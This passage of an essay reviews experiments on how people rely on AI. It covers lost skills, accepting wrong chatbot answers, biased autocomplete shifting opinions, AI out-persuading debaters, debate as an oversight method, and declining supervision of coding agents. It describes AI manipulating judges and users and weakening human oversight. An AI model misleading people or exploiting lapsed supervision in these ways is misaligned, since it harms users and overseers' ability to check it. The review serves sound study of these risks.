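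Other experiments found that students learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant for a single learning session and then tested everyone without it. Students who had no AI improved by about one standard deviation, and those who had it improved by roughly a quarter more. The gain remained when Contractor and Reyes excluded students who broke the rules during the test. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke also found a benefit among 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good marks.

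These results contradict the general claim that people learn less when they use AI. Any harm depends on what the AI does for them. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, people who asked the assistant to explain things gained the most. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was taken away.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to testing an old skill by giving American adults fraction problems of the kind taught at school. In the first experiment, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. A second experiment repeated this with more people and a short test at the start,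 and a third used reading comprehension questions. Each experiment took about 15 minutes or less.

The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a starting test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
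| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, so that everyone they analysed could do basic fractions. But a person who couldn't do fractions at all could get three right by copying from the AI. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group.

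The second experiment fixed this by using the starting test to decide whom to leave out. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or about a fifth of a problem per person out of three problems. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. The results are still evidence of harm, but much less harm than the first experiment suggested.

People skipped partly because they knew their pay didn't depend on their answers. The AI group's extra skipping could explain at most about half of each gap in solving, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest must come from wrong answers, perhaps because the AI group missed the practice the other group got on the earlier problems.

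Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone starts to feel slow and hard. Ten minutes with a chatbot surely didn't make anyone forget fractions. If this explanation is right, people may become less willing to use a skill long before they lose it. For someone who has to act quickly when an AI fails, reluctance and lost skill could have the same effect. But an accountant with a deadline has much more reason to keep trying than a study participant who can skip a question and still get paid.

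In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without access. Access to an AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less determined.

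In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Here too, the help may not have caused the difference, since some people may have asked for it because they found the puzzles harder.

### How long the harm lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the harm might have been short-lived. Two experiments with longer delays got opposite results. Contractor and Reyes found that part of the benefit of AI remained after a week. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*,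 reviews both and concludes that the effects of AI on what people can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became famous for the phrase "cognitive debt". In it, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical activity of people's brains (EEG) while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays, and remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT.

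The study began with 54 people, but only 18 took part in the last session, and some of those were gaining access to ChatGPT rather than losing it. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Weaker connections also don't show that someone writes worse. The study is therefore poor evidence about unaided ability, and the quiz and exam results above are much more useful.

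### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial on emotional dependence, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people talked to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The trial tracked loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

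People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The randomly assigned features had less consistent effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence.

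Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none. The researchers also didn't take the chatbot away to see how people coped. They measured emotional dependence by asking people questions about themselves, which is quite different from measuring D, because someone with a high score might recover within a week of losing the chatbot and someone with a low score might have nobody left to call.

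None of these AI experiments closely matches Storm's test with Google. For a closer match, researchers could let one group use a chatbot for hard tasks, make another group do them without it, and then give both groups easy tasks with the chatbot a click away. They could repeat the easy tasks a month later, with the chatbot still available, to see whether any habit had lasted.

### Hints instead of answers

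The tutoring version in the Turkish school shows that designers can avoid most of the harm without taking the AI away. But unlike the plain chatbot, it gave hints instead of answers and also had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the hints alone. Teachers also had to prepare material for every problem, which is feasible for a mathematics course but not for everything people ask a chatbot.

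Hints from AI can also help people learn something they otherwise wouldn't. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors and no help among 274 participants. People who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, while those with no help improved by less than 2%.

Another option is for the person to do the task and the AI to comment on it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, which Fan describes, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

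AI hints should leave learners some work, but leaving too much can make them give up. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only questions to reflect on. Fan explains that beginners often couldn't act on those questions.

People can also protect their learning without a special tool. Giebl (2023), in *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, recommends thinking before Googling, because trying to recall something makes it easier to remember later. In Anthropic's trial, seven engineers asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes. Four who handed the whole task to the AI averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check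 their code were the slowest, averaging 24% and taking 31 minutes. The groups were tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, but in this trial, understanding the work took little extra time.

Fan distinguishes how an AI is designed from how much of the thinking its users do. Three of the experiments in Fan's review assigned different designs at random, but none could assign how much people thought. A pupil given hints can click through them without reading, while one given a full answer can check every line. So it is likely, but unproven, that people keep their skills if they do more of the thinking themselves.

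Getting people to choose these designs is the harder problem. Most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used the AI for answers even though they could have asked for hints. A school can decide that its pupils get the tutor, but an adult who wants to finish her tax return can switch to a chatbot that does it for her, and companies competing for her business have little reason not to offer one.

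### Tasks that stay the same

The experiments provide little evidence about the loss of old skills, because people don't forget much in an hour or even a month. That evidence has to come from people who have worked with machines for longer, such as doctors and drivers. Fan also warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations. The experiments that measure unaided ability are small, and the records of millions of chatbot conversations show what people ask for but not what they can do afterwards.

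Even a ten-year experiment of this kind would miss changes in the world, because everyone takes the same test. At the software firm that He and colleagues followed, for example, engineers who read code as well as before would still fall behind if they had to review every proposed change without AI. A test of how well they read code would not detect this problem, which comes from the number of changes to review.

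Taking AI away from one person also differs from taking it away from everyone. A lawyer who alone loses her AI has to answer opponents who can still file a hundred pages overnight, but if all lawyers lost it, filings would get shorter and she might do well. Experiments on individuals can't show this difference, because a pupil who solves fractions alone doesn't have to keep up with anyone.

Researchers could test the effect of a changed world more directly by giving experienced engineers two programs that do the same job, one written by people and one mostly by AI, and asking them to repair faults in both without AI. If the engineers did well on the first and badly on the second, their skills would be intact and the AI-written code would be the obstacle.

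## Experiments on whether people can check what an AI tells them

Losing a skill by relying on AI is less dangerous for people who can still tell when the AI is wrong. A tenant who can't understand a lease could manage with a chatbot that misreads one lease in twenty, as long as she noticed the mistake and called a lawyer. Researchers have tested whether people notice, often by deliberately having the AI give wrong or biased answers.

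### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. To measure it, they gave people puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

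In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly explained each answer.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
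| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some errors but not many. They were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

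The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many people reach by themselves, so someone who would have said 10 cents anyway still counts as having followed it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is also a clear case of overreliance, because people could have found these errors by working through the puzzle.

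Even so, consulting this chatbot was better than working alone. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, people with access should solve

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

per cent of them. This is more than 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people would solve about 51%. The calculation assumes that people follow the chatbot equally readily however often it is wrong, which might not hold for a very bad one. But it suggests why people don't learn to check. An AI that is usually right rewards them for not checking, and they pay for it only on the occasions when it fails.

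### Rewards, deadlines and forced pauses

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants a reason to be careful. These participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they found out immediately whether each answer was right.

| Outcome | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
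| Solved the puzzle, AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given rewards and feedback overruled wrong advice twice as often, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that rewards and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. But these people also did much better on puzzles without AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without rewards and feedback, and by about 19 with them. People were thinking harder in general, but wrong advice still did at least as much damage. The comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without AI.

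Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such prompt feedback, and they are often in a hurry. Time pressure made errors harder to catch in the second experiment, which gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20% for those without one. But when the chatbot was right, those with the time limit solved 71%, far more than the 47% that people with unlimited time solved without AI.

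Designers can instead make people slow down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways to do this. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to see it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. The pauses most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

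People disliked the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes the same trade-off and traces such pauses to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". People who can choose their own chatbot may therefore avoid one that makes them wait, just as they may avoid one that gives only hints.

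### People and AI working together

If people could tell good advice from bad, a person with an AI would do better than either alone. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 60, including 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. If she always knew which answer to use, they would score 92. If she chose between their answers by tossing a coin, they would average 70, which is worse than the AI alone.

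*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating content. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the idea that people need to be good at a task to know when to overrule an AI, though the experiments in which people were better than the AI may also have differed in other ways.

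The 2024 analysis gave little evidence that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues have since automated their analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents find and read new experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By late October 2026, they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Newer AI has therefore not solved the problem, although these averages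 don't show whether people accepted too much bad advice or rejected too much good advice.

This time, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the explanations may not have helped them find errors. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that only makes people follow it more often will also raise their scores. The experiments with explanations differed from those without in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

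### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could decline to answer any question. The AI they could consult was nearly always wrong about these details.

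In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a second experiment, which used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Another experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Without AI, people answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people consulted the AI a little less and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people who faced the same stakes without AI.

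In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries do at the top of search results. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer.

The experiments show how people treat a fluent answer that they can't check. They can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI would get wrong, and some stronger models answered most of them correctly. Someone who doesn't remember the turtle can't tell that "green" is wrong, but she can know that she doesn't remember it, and the AI's answer seems to have made people overlook this.

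### Suggestions that change opinions

AI can also influence people without telling them anything false. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

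*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Again, the views people expressed in a survey after writing moved toward the side the AI favoured, and most people were unaware of the suggestions' effect. *Science Advances* published the final version in March 2026.

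According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and whether people with felony convictions should vote. Views moved by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and they moved even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Warnings that the AI might be biased made no meaningful difference.

It isn't surprising that warnings failed, because a warning can make someone check a suspicious fact, but a suggestion such as "the death penalty costs taxpayers millions" may be true. The bias is in which true things the assistant suggests, and a writer who sees only her own screen can't compare them with the suggestions it could have made. In his dispute with Christiano about message filters, Dai worried that an AI could change people's moral views through friendly conversation over months. These assistants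 shifted opinions on moral questions within a single writing task, though a half-point shift is far from a reversal of someone's views, and the survey came right after the writing.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings relative to that group, and how many points further AI moved them in the same experiment.

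| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have said in their place.

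The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it sent. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

People were bad at telling which of these claims were true. They were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones.

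AI also persuaded people to give away money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion later disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was detectable. These results are reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger's chatbot, but less so about an assistant someone consults every day, which could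 renew the effect before it fades.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

An AI with good evidence can talk people out of false beliefs, so persuasion isn't harmful in itself. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. People's belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

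Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025, whether they told participants they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This suggests that the facts and arguments persuaded people, rather than any special authority a machine has.

However, false arguments can also persuade people. In 2026, Costello and colleagues asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it about as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

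The people who gave up conspiracy theories in 2024 ended with more accurate beliefs because the AI gave them accurate information. The 2026 experiments cast doubt on whether they would have noticed false information. AI conversations can therefore make people's beliefs more accurate without making them better at checking those beliefs.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

Another way to check an AI is to have a second AI attack its answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed doing this through debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks an answer. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false answer when the other side points it out.

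Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. This resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, except that the AI may have been told to defend a wrong answer.

In the first experiments, debates about reading passages often failed to make judges more accurate, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Debate worked better when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered 88% of questions about such stories correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Software showed the judges which quotations really came from the story, so they had some evidence that didn't depend on either debater.

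*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the experiments of 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with a single adviser (consultancy) than with debate when the adviser had the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

The newest experiments use questions about real subjects instead of a hidden story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. A judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a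 difference that could easily be due to chance.

After reading a debate, judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy had started below 50%, and part of the improvement came from correcting false beliefs. Groups did better, with the accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

On related questions the debate hadn't covered, the share of correct choices rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues nonetheless say that the benefit transferred to these questions.

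AI judges were less consistent than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. So replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is not a safe way to save time.

Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used jargon, faulty logic or similar tricks, verdicts moved toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

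### When both systems make the same mistake

In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always argued for the true statement, so the judge always had a chance to hear it. A person who consults two AI systems about a real question has no such guarantee. Both may give the same wrong answer, which leaves no disagreement to debate.

Assigning them opposite sides may not help either. Suppose a tenant has two AI systems debate whether her landlord may raise the rent, and both rely on a law that parliament repealed last year. One argues that the law allows the increase and the other that it doesn't. The tenant may judge their arguments well and still get the wrong answer if the new law is different, because neither system mentions it.

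Such shared errors may become more common as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warned that this could weaken panels of AI judges.

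A second opinion helps little when both advisers make the same mistakes, so the tenant would do better to consult a different kind of source, such as the text of the law. In mathematics, that source can be a proof checker.

### Which errors people catch

People catch errors mainly in tasks they could do themselves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who did better on a short intelligence test rejected the AI's wrong answers more often, and people who trusted AI more rejected them less often. If checking a task takes much the same ability as doing it, someone who loses a skill through relying on AI will also become worse at noticing when the AI fails. In the earlier formula, a fall in U would then also make A less safe.

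People also catch errors when something outside the conversation reveals them, such as immediate feedback or a quotation they can compare with its source. They mostly miss false facts about things they don't remember, inaccurate claims among many plausible ones, and bias in what an assistant suggests. These are the errors they would be most exposed to in a world too complicated to follow, where they would know little to compare with the AI's answer.

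People who suspect an AI has made an error may still miss it if they only ask the same AI again. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people solving a quiz with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Nine of those who relied on it too much paused for a long time before writing to it again, which may mean they had doubts. They then edited their follow-up questions instead of looking for another source. One participant who disagreed with an answer recalled, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

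## Records of people using intermediaries over months and years

Researchers study lasting habits and the loss of old skills using records of what people did over months or years, such as chat logs, browsing histories and hospital registers. These records cover people doing their own work, often in far greater numbers than any experiment. But nobody randomly assigned people to use AI, so most of the patterns have more than one possible explanation.

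### More users, more use or better tools

By July 2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user.

The total number of messages is the number of users multiplied by the average number each one sends. New users alone can make it grow enormously, even if existing users rely on AI no more than before. The average can also be misleading, as these invented figures show.

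| | Early users | Weekly messages from each | New users | Weekly messages from each | All messages | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 0 | – | 2,000 | 20 |
| Second year | 100 | 30 | 300 | 10 | 6,000 | 15 |

The average falls by a quarter, even though every early user sends 50% more messages. To find out whether people come to rely more on AI, a researcher has to follow people who joined at about the same time.

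*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked the use of ordinary consumer accounts over time. Use grew within every group of users, so new users can't explain all of ChatGPT's growth. This is the best evidence so far that people who already use an AI intermediary come to use it more.

The average number of messages per person can rise without anyone sending more if researchers count only people who are still active. Suppose half of a group send 30 messages a week and half send 10. If the light users quit, the average rises from 20 to 30.

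OpenAI also released better models during this period, so people may have sent more messages because ChatGPT could now answer questions it used to get wrong. In the earlier notation, A would have risen, but U may not have changed at all. The timing of the growth could help separate habit from better tools. Habit would make people's use rise with the months since they joined, whenever they joined, while better tools would make old and new users both send more in the same months, soon after a release.

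Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by purpose. According to Harvard, nobody on the team saw what users had written. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression made up small shares. So people often used ChatGPT to learn about the world, though those who asked for practical guidance may also have acted on the answers.

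Chat logs don't include what people learn elsewhere. A man who goes from asking ChatGPT 10 questions a week to asking 20 relies on it more, but it isn't his main source of information if he also reads two newspapers and asks his brother-in-law all his questions about money.

### Search pages that answer the question

People can also start using AI without deciding to. Google puts an AI-written summary above the results of some searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 and found that 58% had made at least one search that produced a summary. Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that only 13% visited the website of a generative AI.

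AI summaries in search results can increase reliance on AI even when nobody's habits change. Someone who looks up the same bus timetable on Google every week starts getting her answer from AI once Google adds a summary to the results.

Pew collected 68,879 searches, of which 18% produced a summary, and looked at what people did next.

| After the search | Summary shown | No summary |
|---|---|---|
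| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

If the summaries caused the difference in clicks, they roughly halved how often people opened an ordinary result. Almost nobody opened the sources that the summary cited, so few people can have checked the summary against them.

But Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word and only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may see the answer on the results page even without an AI summary.

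Differences in the kinds of searches people make could in principle explain the whole gap in clicks between searches with and without a summary. Suppose people click after 17% of short searches and 7% of questions, whether or not there is a summary. If questions make up 90% of searches with a summary and 20% of those without, people click 8% of the time when there is a summary and 15% when there isn't. Those two rates match Pew's, even though the summaries in this example have no effect on clicks. The real mix is probably less lopsided, so I would be surprised if it explained the whole gap, but we can't tell from Pew's comparison how much it explains.

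Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may not have seen the page that Pew recorded. The data cover a single month and compare searches with each other, not the same person's habits before and after Google introduced summaries. Even without AI, people often didn't click, since about two-thirds of all searches ended with the person searching again or leaving Google without opening a result.

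### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people who had used it a little with people who had used it a lot. A "turn" is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

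| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

The newer users in the first row had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times and the experienced users about 750 times. In the second row, the newer users had used it about ten times.

The first row alone suggests that people stop supervising the agent as they get used to it, but the second makes this less clear. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt to stop the agent halfway through. Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble.

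People may also lose little by giving up approvals, because someone who has clicked "yes" forty times in an afternoon has probably stopped reading the requests. Similarly, reviewers at the software firm that He and colleagues followed approved more and more code without comment.

People who interrupt more often aren't necessarily watching carefully, though. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Across all users, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical than Anthropic and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones.

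The averages also don't show whether the same people do both things. Some experienced users might approve everything without watching, while others approve actions one at a time and interrupt constantly. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. A better measure of supervision would be the share of an agent's serious mistakes that people stop in time. Researchers could estimate it by planting harmless mistakes and measuring what share of them users catch.

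Another difficulty is that few people reach 750 sessions. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show whether their trust changed.

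Anthropic also measured how long Claude works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks. The new users may have brought easier tasks or trusted Claude less, which would shorten the longest turns even if existing users hadn't changed how they used Claude.

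Among Anthropic staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes or because they had stopped watching.

People supervised AI agents less on difficult work. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions). Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. This finding comes closer to supporting the argument from complexity than anything in the ChatGPT figures, but it shows only that people checked less, not that they couldn't have understood the work.

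### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people's reluctance to give up AI had undermined one of its experiments. In early 2025 it had paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

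METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference. METR believes the true benefit was larger, because developers had begun keeping certain tasks out of the experiment.

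The developers chose which tasks to submit before METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

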